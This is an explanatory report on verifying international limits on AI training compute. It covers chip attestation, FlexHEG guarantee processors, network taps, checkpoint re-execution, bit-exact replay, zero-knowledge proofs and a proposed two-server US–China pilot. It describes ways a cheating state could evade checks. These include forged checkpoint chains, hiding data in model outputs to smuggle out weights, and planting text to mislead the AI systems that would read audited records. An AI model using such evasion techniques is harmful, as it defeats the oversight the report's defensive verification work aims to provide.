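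A developer would probably not want a rival to see how many tokens or exactly how much compute a run used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the devices combine detailed "receipts" into a simpler claim. The verifier might then learn only that the run used less than 1.33 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP, the figure given earlier as equivalent to a limit of 10²⁵ model FLOP. The prover would keep the full certificate for use in a dispute.

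The prover could also withhold a certificate. A verifier that receives certificates 417 and 419 can ask for 418. Compute accounting would also show the missing chip time. A stricter option is offline licensing, in which chips slow down or stop unless they receive confirmation that the certificates have arrived.

Licensing would let the verifier disable a rival's data centres, which few governments would accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that a small, known group of the prover's own chips could issue the licences. The verifier would watch those chips' communications, so it would learn of every licence but could not refuse one.

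An altered chip hidden in the cluster could do unrecorded work. To prevent this, compliant chips could exchange data only with chips that have a valid certificate, and encrypt their traffic so that other chips could not read it.

### Why rivals would distrust the signature

A valid signature shows only that someone used the right key. The manufacturer normally installs the key, certifies it and signs firmware updates. If the manufacturer kept a copy of the key, or certified one for a chip that didn't exist, it could produce a convincing record of a run that never took place. Its government might order it to do this. The danger depends on who made the chips and where they are.

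| Chips | What the verifier would fear | What the prover would fear |
|---|---|---|
| American chips in the United States, with China checking | The maker signs false reports for its government | Little from its own country's chips |
| American chips in China, with the United States checking | Chinese engineers extract the keys or alter the chips | A hidden means of spying on the chips or disabling them |
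| Chinese chips in China, with the United States checking | The maker signs false reports for its government | Little from its own country's chips |

Changing who holds the keys would help a little. Birkholz and colleagues note that the checking party can store the keys of individual devices instead of trusting everything a manufacturer endorses. Treaty inspectors could watch each chip create a new key when they register it. Baker and colleagues add that the parties could revoke the designer's authority to sign updates and jointly work out the approved measurements. But a chip with a hidden flaw could leak the new key as easily as the old one.

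The prover has the chips in its own buildings, and researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine can defeat confidential computing. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia does not claim that its version withstands sophisticated tampering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that confidential computing can already support some verification, but that its confidentiality is unlikely to hold against every state.

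Ordinary security flaws are a problem too. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD. Chip designers compete mainly on speed, and Nvidia's AI chips have no separate region reserved for security functions, although the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended one. Firmware updates can correct some flaws, but others are in the hardware, and fixing them would require the owner to replace the chips.

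### The nuclear record

Nuclear arms control never produced a complex electronic device that both rivals trusted. It mostly didn't need one, because the main American and Soviet treaties limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which inspectors and satellites could count.

Checking warheads would have been harder because their design is secret. An instrument would have to measure the radiation from a closed container and show only whether the contents passed a test, an arrangement called an information barrier. The host must be sure the instrument cannot leak the design, and the inspectors must be sure the host has not rigged it to accept a dummy. Whichever side supplies the electronics could hide something in them. After the measurement, the host might not let the inspectors take the instrument home to examine it.

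The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such instruments from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They built prototypes but never put them into routine use. Britain and Norway later developed a simple information barrier. Physicists at Princeton built another around a 1970s processor, reasoning that nobody could have planted a backdoor in it for this purpose. An AI chip is a much harder case because an H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and no old, simple design can do its job.

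Inspectors relied more on seals and cameras, which are easier to understand but fallible. Petrie and Aarne cite research showing that people could defeat some Cold War seals, but argue that a prover would still struggle to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

### Open designs and sample inspection

One way to address the trust problem is to publish the design and check that the chips match it. Inspectors would pick chips at random and destroy them by stripping away their layers one at a time, photographing each layer with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have about 100 layers, but laboratories can save time by examining different layers on different copies of the chip.

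If a prover had altered 5,000 of 100,000 chips, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip, though the laboratory would still have to notice the change. A backdoor in the published design would be in every chip, so comparing the chips with the design would not reveal it. To find it, someone has to understand the whole design, which is why most proposals try to keep the part that must be trusted small. The same applies to software. Some programs for isolating workloads from one another have only tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in Linux.

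Publishing an AI chip's entire design would also expose valuable trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the loss may be smaller than it seems because thieves have reportedly already taken much of this information, but that is unlikely to reassure chip companies.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would put the trusted functions in a separate, simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the AI chip's data, check agreed rules and sign the results. A secure enclosure around both chips would reveal tampering or respond to it by erasing the keys. Petrie and Aarne think evidence of tampering is enough for verification. An enclosure that disables the chip is needed only if the system must also prevent future violations.

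The guarantee processor's design could be public because it would contain few of the AI chip's trade secrets. To guard against backdoors, the parties could install several processors from different makers and compare their outputs. With three processors, the parties could accept the majority output. If there were only two, one American and one Chinese, a disagreement would reveal a problem but not which processor was at fault.

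Petrie and Aarne favour placing the processor in the network card, which data pass through on their way to other servers. They estimate that encrypting this traffic would take computing power equal to about 0.5 per cent of an H100's. Encrypting the traffic between a chip and its memory would take about 11 per cent, but a device there could observe more of the computation.

The rules could be updated, and the processor could accept a new version only if enough parties had signed it. If a treaty required both states' signatures, neither could change the rules alone, but either could block an urgent security fix.

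Petrie and Aarne put the cost of developing a working version at $10 million to $100 million. The tasks in their plan add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining and installing the parts. If integration were easy, deployment could take two to four years. If manufacturers had to build the system into new chips, those chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development. A project starting in December 2026 would therefore finish between late 2028 and late 2034. Funding has been modest so far. Baker and colleagues record $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more generally.

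Installing the equipment could cost more than developing it. At about $31,000 per H100, a million chips cost $31 billion, so equipment that added 1 per cent to that would cost $310 million. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an increase of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but concede that flawless protection is implausible until the technology is widely used. They expect early versions to need physical inspections. That weakens the original appeal of FlexHEGs, which was that states could verify claims without knowing where the chips were.

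### Devices outside the chip

Cankaya rejects the search for chips that both sides trust and proposes that a state never trust a digital chip made abroad, even after inspecting it. Each state would rely on its own processors and compare their results with the other side's. The two sides would share only analogue components simple enough for both to inspect. Network taps would provide the evidence, and the parties would re-execute samples of the recorded work.

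Monitoring AI chips with external devices avoids having to redesign them. Cankaya wants a system that the parties could install in weeks or months for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These are targets rather than estimates from a finished system. The equipment would also need guards and cameras, and it would measure indirectly some of what a protected counter on the chip could record directly.

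For an agreement between the United States and China in the next few years, outside devices are the better main source of evidence. Chip attestation could still support them at little extra cost. If a certificate and a network recording disagreed, the verifier would know where to investigate, and a cheater would have to forge two kinds of evidence that match.

### Where attestation is already enough

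Attestation works much better when the parties trust the chipmaker and the operator has little chance of mounting a sophisticated physical attack. Petrie and Aarne think current confidential computing may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat it. Close allies that buy the same chips are in a similar position. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. This can keep both the model and the test questions private.

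Attestation is also useful for exported chips. The United States can trust an American manufacturer's keys more readily than China can, and it could ask a foreign buyer to show that its chips are genuine, run approved firmware and remain in the declared country. Seals and occasional inspections would make tampering riskier. These measures may be enough against commercial resellers, though not against a hostile government.

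Rivals could also begin with a few jointly guarded servers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that even prototype quantities of trusted hardware would let states run evaluations whose results both sides accept. Each side could inspect a few machines far more thoroughly than a national fleet, and neither would have to put its most valuable models on them.

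## Checking a declared run against recorded evidence

A verifier who doubts the signatures of a rival's chips can still repeat some of the declared work and check whether it gives the declared result. Most proposals for this follow the pattern of the fingerprinting device described earlier. The verifier receives hashes of the records while the chips are working and later picks some at random. A machine the verifier trusts then reruns that part of the work, and the verifier learns whether the results match.

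The prover must hand over the hashes before it learns what the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could run a forbidden model and prepare legitimate-looking records only for the parts to be checked. The verifier checks a sample because repeating all of a rival's work would take data centres as large as the rival's own.

### Snapshots and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced this pattern to the debate on AI treaties. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) In Shavit's design, each chip's firmware would pause the chip at random moments, copy the model parameters in its memory to the prover's storage, and save a hash of the copy for inspectors. The moments must be random because a prover that knew the schedule could swap in harmless parameters just before each snapshot. One snapshot per chip every ten days would be enough.

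An inspector can learn almost nothing from a snapshot of a model's parameters alone. But the parameters at any moment are almost entirely determined by the starting values, the settings, the data and the order of the data. Shavit therefore requires the prover to keep a training transcript that contains all of these, along with checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals. For every snapshot, the prover must supply a transcript of the training that produced it. A prover that had secretly trained a model could not explain the snapshots from that training unless it could forge a transcript.

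To test a transcript, the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It starts from the earlier one, repeats the k training steps in between on the recorded data, and measures how far the result is from the later one:

‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

Here W(i+k) is the recorded checkpoint, W′(i+k) is the one produced by repeating the computation, and ε is a small allowance for numerical noise. The check runs on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the prover's data stay private.

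With 8 million tokens in each batch, the 150-billion-parameter example run has 1.25 million steps. Repeating 100 segments of 100 steps each would take only 0.8 per cent of the original computation, or about 50,000 chip-hours.

Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips to read the hashes and look for tampering. For a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP and a prover that owns 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, if the run reached at least twice the limit. Snapshots from before a run passes the limit don't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped there.

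Shavit estimated that 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten now count 20.2 million frontier chips, so the same method might need about twice as many inspectors.

### Proof of learning and proof of training data

Shavit took the idea of repeating segments of training from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), in which Jia and colleagues proposed a way for developers to show that they had trained a model themselves. The developer saves intermediate states of the model, a list of the data used at each step, signatures of those data, and the training settings. Jia and colleagues wanted checking a proof to take less computation than producing it, and producing it to add little to the computation needed for training.

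The first versions of proof-of-learning were insecure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes later attacks that produce false proofs with little computation. The verifier has to accept small differences caused by numerical noise, and it repeats only a few segments, chosen by a rule of thumb. An attacker can construct a chain of checkpoints that passes these tests without doing the training. The attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) exposed weaknesses that researchers cannot fully repair until they understand optimisation better. Nobody can yet prove that producing a convincing chain of checkpoints takes as much computation as the training itself.

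Rival states make the problem harder. Someone who has stolen a model lacks the real transcript and wants to spend less than the training cost, but a state that has secretly trained a model knows the real transcript and might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run to disguise it. Shavit calls a method that could withstand such a state "proof-of-training-transcript" and leaves finding one as an open problem.

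A prover could use some simple tricks, such as claiming that the parameters in a snapshot are random starting values from before training, or reporting one long run as several short ones that each start where the last ended. Shavit would block both by requiring the prover to generate all starting values from a short seed with a known random-number generator. The verifier can repeat that step, and trained parameters would not match the result. The prover could also commit to its data and settings before training, when it cannot know what parameters will result. Committing to data in advance is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data as it trains.

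*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) broadened the goal to "proof-of-training-data", meaning any protocol that convinces a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. Such a protocol could also establish how much data and compute the training used. In one of the paper's checks, the developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training. Another relies on models temporarily overfitting data they have just trained on. If the training transcript includes a document just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should predict the document unusually well.

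In experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. This is encouraging but no guarantee, because a state could develop new attacks in private. Shavit points out that the verifier has an advantage because the prover must commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will apply later. The verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

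### From network tap to verdict

Shavit's snapshots depend on firmware that a rival may not trust. Cankaya's working paper moves the recording from the chips to the network cables, using taps, which copy the data passing along a cable. Taps are already common outside AI. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. Cankaya's system would work as follows:

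1. A tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers and sends the verifier a hash of each bundle of data. It does not interpret the contents.
2. The prover keeps the data and writes a manifest, which states what work each series of hashes belongs to.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends the list over a one-way link to a small evaluation facility inside the prover's site.
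4. The prover delivers the matching data to the facility, along with the software versions and other details needed to repeat the work.
5. At least three separate machines check the data against the hashes and run the work again. The prover trusts one machine, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
6. Each machine tests whether the work complied with the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
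7. If the machines reach the same verdict, a minimal result leaves the facility. When nothing is wrong, this could be just the hashes they checked.

The machines need chips and software from different suppliers, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. They might fill only three server racks, which guards can protect much more strictly than a whole data centre. Because the hashes are permanent, the verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat has to anticipate tests that don't exist yet.

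If the prover cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the repeated work gives a different result, the parties have to investigate. If the machines disagree, no result is released. A rigged machine could disagree deliberately to leak secret information one bit at a time, so the parties would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

Checking a rule about the work's purpose is harder than repeating the work. To check a ban on fraud, for example, Cankaya suggests having AI systems inside the facility read the sampled records. A prover might plant text to mislead these systems, and it is not yet known how well they would resist this.

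Repeating the work of a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. In Cankaya's design, each party's simple trusted processor sends the inputs to an untrusted AI chip but withholds the declared output. The simple processor then compares the chip's result with the declared output, so a rigged chip can't fake a match without access to that output.

### Splitters and cross-checks in place of a trusted chip

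The verifier will want to use taps it has built itself, and the prover will fear that they leak secrets. Because rivals find it hard to trust each other's chips, Cankaya uses optical splitters, in which two fused glass fibres divide a beam of light. A splitter has no electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

The verifier's tap sends its hashes through a splitter, so the prover receives the same signal as the verifier. The prover calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with this signal to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap might still hide information in the timing or shape of the light pulses, so a device belonging to the prover removes it by receiving the hashes and resending them at its own pace. A second splitter lets the verifier check whether that device changed the hashes.

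The prover could use the network traffic to smuggle out the results of secret work. To help prevent this, the fingerprinting device designed by Cankaya and colleagues overwrites the parts of each data packet that a sender can normally choose freely, such as port numbers. The replacement values must be random, but neither side can let the other choose them, so each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The result is unpredictable if at least one of the numbers was random.

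A prover could leak far more data through messages hidden in a model's answers than through signals disguised as hardware failures, which would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token if the verifier tolerates small numerical differences when it repeats the work. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

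The device existed only as a design and a software simulation when its designers published it in April 2026. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Even a perfect device would only make it hard to get the results of secret computation out of the data centre, and would not stop the computation itself. Guards and sensors would also have to ensure that results did not leave by other routes, such as radio or signals sent along the power lines.

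### Why training is harder to tap

A network tap at the boundary of a few hundred chips that serve users records mainly text and files, which are compact and easy to interpret. A training run has no comparable boundary because its chips exchange gradients across the whole cluster.

The verifier could tap only the links into and out of the cluster. The taps would then record the training data going in and the model coming out, but little of the computation in between. The verifier could instead tap the links inside the cluster, but these carry far more data, and the numbers are hard to interpret without the prover's manifest. Devices that intercept and resend this internal traffic would also slow the training.

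Splitters that copy random samples of the light would cause no such delay, but they divert part of the signal, and Amodo Design is still testing whether the fastest links can tolerate the loss. Cankaya's design is therefore much further along for inference than for training. A treaty that limits training runs would need these internal taps, saved checkpoints of the kind Shavit proposed, or both.

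### Why identical work gives different numbers

Whatever the source of the records, the verifier has to decide whether the result of a repeated computation matches the recorded one. Computers round numbers after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

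An AI chip adds up many numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the total. That order depends on the type of chip, the software version, how the developer has divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips process together (the batch size). A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large open model received the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers.

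#### Statistical comparison

Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences and measure whether they are larger than honest work would produce. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the prover and verifier use the same random seed, the noise is identical, and only differences in the underlying scores can lead them to different tokens. The verifier then calculates

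difference = total for its own choice − total for the prover's token

using its own scores for both. The difference is zero if the tokens are the same, small if they were nearly tied, and often large if the prover used another model. The verifier averages it over many tokens.

In tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly identify models compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It was less effective when the verifier had to allow for several types of chip. In that case, the standard version could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the 30-billion-parameter model's answers.

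A variant compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values, and it needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit models. But it does not check how the prover chose the tokens, so a prover could run any text through the declared model and record genuine fingerprints.

#### Exact replay

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness has identifiable causes. Two widely used inference programs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the following stayed the same:

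- the type of chip
- the model's weights and their number format
- the way the model was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size

The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Of the five conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

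Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, so the verifier doesn't have to own the same chips as the prover. In a test on the attention layers of a 4-billion-parameter model, with an input of 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million recorded values exactly. Checking 3,200 sequences a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters would take an estimated thirty or more server processors, because the imitation adds at least a tenfold overhead to the theoretical requirement of about three.

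Exact replay can also expose some hidden work. If the prover secretly adds requests to a batch, the rounding of the declared answers will usually change. But batch size stopped affecting the results when models read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so extra requests batched with long prompts could escape notice. The verifier would have to look for them in the chip-hours that the declared work doesn't account for.

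Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical comparison to remain necessary where companies use mixed hardware and software. A treaty can instead require the prover to record the details needed to replay a run exactly. The extra recording is worthwhile because a simple pass-or-fail result leaves no room for hidden messages or for argument about how much difference is innocent.

#### Evidence from training

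The results from DiFR and Cankaya's replay experiments all concern inference. Training also involves the backward pass and the exchange of gradients, where software more often sums numbers in the order they arrive. Developers can choose slower methods that use a fixed order, and some already do so to make their runs more stable.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. The trainer calculates with extra precision and rounds the intermediate results. Where two chips might round in opposite directions, the trainer records the direction it used so that the verifier can round the same way. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number in the example run.

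*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports a test on a larger model, though on only one type of chip. Making training exactly repeatable slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The slowdown could be much greater for still larger models, because one common way of dividing a large model among chips lost 64 to 89 per cent of its communication speed under repeatable settings. The proposed remedy, custom software for that step, does not exist yet.

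| Source | Kind of work | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Inference | 30 billion parameters | Statistical match |
| Cankaya's imitation of Nvidia chips | Inference | 4 billion | Exact match on different hardware |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training | 117 million | Exact match across three types of chip |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Training | 7 billion | Exact repetition on eight H100s |

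### How many records to check

The sampling formula given earlier for fingerprinted records applies to re-execution too. If a share p of the records is false, all n records in a random sample are honest with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of the records are false, a verifier who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. If 0.1 per cent are false, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. In general, a 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of records that are false.

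| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If the same share of records is false, a randomly picked record is as likely to be false in a set of a billion as in a set of a million.

A treaty, however, usually limits a fixed amount of compute, which is a smaller share of a larger cluster. Over 90 days, a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 26 per cent of the chip-hours of 10,000 H100s, and ten checks would probably find it. On a million H100s, the same run would use only 0.26 per cent, and the verifier would need about 1,150 checks for the same chance of finding it. That is still very little work for a cluster of that size, and far easier than accounting for all but 0.26 per cent of its chip-hours.

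These figures assume that the prover cannot predict or influence which records are selected, and that each record covers the same amount of compute. If records covered different amounts, a prover could pack a whole forbidden run into a few huge ones, and the verifier would have to make larger records more likely to be selected.

Each check must also reject false records and pass honest ones. If one honest record in a thousand fails because of a software fault, 3,000 checks of honest records will produce three false alarms on average. Sampling can find false records, but not work that left no record.

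### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cankaya's design requires the prover's data to enter a facility that contains the verifier's machines. A zero-knowledge proof could make that unnecessary. The prover runs a calculation and produces a short proof that a model with a given hash gave a given result. The verifier can check the proof quickly, without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

The difficulty is that the proof is slow to produce. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate of about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for each token. A verifier that already has the complete answer can check all of it in one pass, so 803 seconds is the more relevant figure for an audit.

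At that speed, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 28 chips could produce 3,000. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, Cankaya calculates that proofs from 100 chips could show each day, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. A model a hundred times larger might need ten times as many chips for proofs, if proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in the zkLLM tests.

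Current proof systems use whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. That may be good enough for a statistical comparison. An exact match would require the proof to reproduce the chip's rounding, and nobody knows yet how much more computation that would take.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, with verification in under half a second. The input was only 512 tokens long and the time covers only the main operations, so the improvement over zkLLM is smaller than the reported proving times suggest. In the protocol, the developer commits to a finished model before the auditor picks the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves how well the model did on the questions. This could show that a secret model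 had passed an agreed test, but not how much compute went into training it.

Proving the training itself takes much more computing time. Liang and colleagues cite a system that took about 15 minutes per training step on a small image-recognition model. Even at that speed, proving all 1.25 million steps of the example run one after another would take more than 35 years.

### A proposal for proving a frontier run

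Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that this overhead comes from trying to prove everything. In their proposal, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the model before training begins. During the run, the chips produce hashes of selected intermediate results, and taps record the traffic between servers. The taps give the auditor evidence that the developer did not produce, which makes it harder for the developer to invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.

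When the auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it on ordinary AI chips and supplies the intermediate values. The proof covers only a random sample of the arithmetic and uses the same sampling formula. Checking 4,605 randomly chosen entries from a large multiplication leaves about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of the entries. Unlike earlier systems, this one would prove the chip's actual floating-point arithmetic.

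The proof could also carry a running total of compute:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t

Each proof would confirm that the total was still below a limit the developer had committed to before the run. Under a treaty, a rival could then check the compute count without learning the model's design, which no existing method allows.

According to the proposal, a proof of concept could be ready to deploy in about 36 months, or by mid-2029. It would add an estimated 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because the training must be exactly repeatable. The developer would also need about 81 terabytes of storage to keep the weights from the latest 100 steps. To let the auditor check older steps, the developer would have to keep weights from many more steps or be able to recreate them from saved checkpoints.

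The 36-month estimate depends on progress on thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving that the backward pass was computed correctly, which the paper says nobody has done for a model with even a million parameters. This presumably refers to floating-point arithmetic, since the paper also describes a system that proved fine-tuning steps on a 13-billion-parameter model in integer arithmetic. If this problem can't be solved, the protocol would need to be redesigned.

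The first version would cover only the main training run of a dense model. Most frontier models now use a mixture of experts, and developers do a growing share of training by reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat both as later extensions, along with runs spread over several data centres. Until those extensions exist, a developer could prove that a modest base model complied with the limit and then do the most important training in a way the proof doesn't cover.

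## Running a small bilateral pilot

In most experiments described so far, researchers tested their own methods on their own chips. Rival governments would want to see these methods work on equipment both sides had inspected, against people trying to cheat, before relying on them. They could start with a pilot involving two parties, one claim to verify and a couple of servers.

A small pilot would put few secrets at risk, because the parties could use a public model and invented requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says confidential computing and similar tools can already support limited-scale checks on low-sensitivity computations. Checking highly sensitive computations would require serious investment in data-centre security. Engineers could also replace a faulty probe or rewrite a test within days, because they would have only one other party to consult.

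The two sides would lose little if the pilot failed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000. If one side secretly trained on all of them for six weeks, it would get about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP at 40 per cent MFU, less than 1/400 of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit.

One risk of a pilot is that a government could join to look cooperative while putting off harder commitments. Another is that its engineers would learn how the detectors work.

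### The Joint Verification Experiment

American and Soviet scientists ran a pilot of this kind in 1988. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither state had ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Soviet Union preferred seismometers, which record the shaking from a distance. The Reagan administration wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

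The cable method brought foreign instruments close to a weapon. Seismic readings were less intrusive but depended on local geology. An explosion at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, produced stronger distant signals than one of the same size in Nevada. During the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit, based on seismic estimates that many seismologists thought did not allow enough for this difference.

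Soviet and American experts visited each other's test sites in January 1988. On 17 August a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The teams took readings near the bombs and compared them with seismic records. The experiment did not settle which method was better, so the negotiators kept both. A new verification protocol, signed in June 1990, allowed either method for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that December.

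The 1988 teams had the advantages of a treaty that already set a numerical limit and an experiment in which nobody tried to cheat. An AI pilot has to include deliberate cheating, because a prover can keep changing how its chips behave. The most useful precedent is the calibration. After measuring an explosion at the other's site, each side could interpret readings taken from a distance with less risk of a false accusation. Recordings of known workloads on a rival's servers could serve the same purpose.

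### The procedure

1. The parties choose one narrow claim that a test could prove false, such as "this cluster ran only inference in this period". With a claim like "this cluster is safe", they would end up arguing about what counted as a failure.
2. They choose a site where neither side does secret work and a model whose weights anyone can download.
3. They agree on the equipment and order more copies than they need. Each side takes a random sample apart, and they install some of the rest.
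4. They record reference data for every kind of declared work, including idling, while both sides control the servers.
5. An independent institute inserts violations without telling the team that has to find them. It gives both sides a hash of its schedule beforehand.
6. Independent testers attack the system with full knowledge of its design. The inserted violations measure performance against tricks that someone has already thought of, while the testers look for new ones.
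7. The parties publish the failures along with the successes, under rules they agreed before testing began. They might hold back the details of an unrepaired flaw for, say, 90 days.

### An illustration with two servers

This plan is an illustration, and no government has adopted it. An American and a Chinese team each operate one server with eight H100s at a university in a third country. Each team claims that for six weeks its server only runs inference on an open model with 8 billion parameters. The teams check each other's servers with a current probe on every chip and a network tap on each server.

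| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Agree on the claim, the pass marks and the rules for publication |
| 5–8 | Inspect and install the equipment |
| 9–12 | Record reference data |
| 13–18 | Run the service with hidden violations |
| 19–22 | Let independent testers attack the system |
| 23–24 | Repeat disputed tests |
| 25–26 | Publish the results |

The parties fix the pass marks in the first four weeks, before anyone has seen a result.

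| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Each side takes apart 20 of 60 probes | Neither side finds an unexplained difference from the design |
| Hidden training | At least 46 episodes of 10 minutes to 4 hours, each on all eight chips of a server | The checkers miss no more than one |
| False alarms | Six weeks of service | The checkers raise no more than one |
| False records | About 60 among 3,000 re-executed records | The checkers find them all |
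| Honest records | The other 2,940 or so | No more than three fail |
| Open attack | Four weeks | After repairs, no known attack can hide an hour of training |

If six of the 60 probes had hidden alterations, each side would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one in its sample.

The figure of 46 episodes comes from a standard calculation. If the checkers' true detection rate were only 90 per cent, they would have slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of missing at most one. Passing would therefore give the parties 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was above 90 per cent, but only for the kinds of violation the institute had tried. The test is demanding, since a system that caught 95 per cent of episodes would pass only about a third of the time, and one that caught 99 per cent would pass 92 per cent of the time. The institute keeps the exact number of episodes secret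 so that the checkers don't become less careful after finding the forty-sixth.

Checkers could catch every episode by raising alarms constantly, so the false-alarm mark matters as much. With one false alarm in six weeks, the parties could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate for the two servers was below about one every nine days. If each of the sixteen chips had its own monitor with the false-alarm rate that Kimpson measured, the monitors would produce about 1,800 false alarms in that time. The checkers would therefore have to pool readings across chips and over time, as described earlier.

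For the records test, the institute has the operators answer 2 per cent of requests with a slightly different model. The checkers re-execute 500 random records a week. If the checkers find all of the roughly 60 false records in their sample, the parties can be 95 per cent confident that re-execution catches at least about 95 per cent of such substitutions.

A failed test wouldn't have to end the pilot. The engineers could repair the system and repeat the test with new violations, as long as they also published the first result.

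### Pilots under way

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the closest existing project, a system that the start-up is building at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Like the example, the system's first version uses two servers with eight H100s each. It will test claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model they have loaded.

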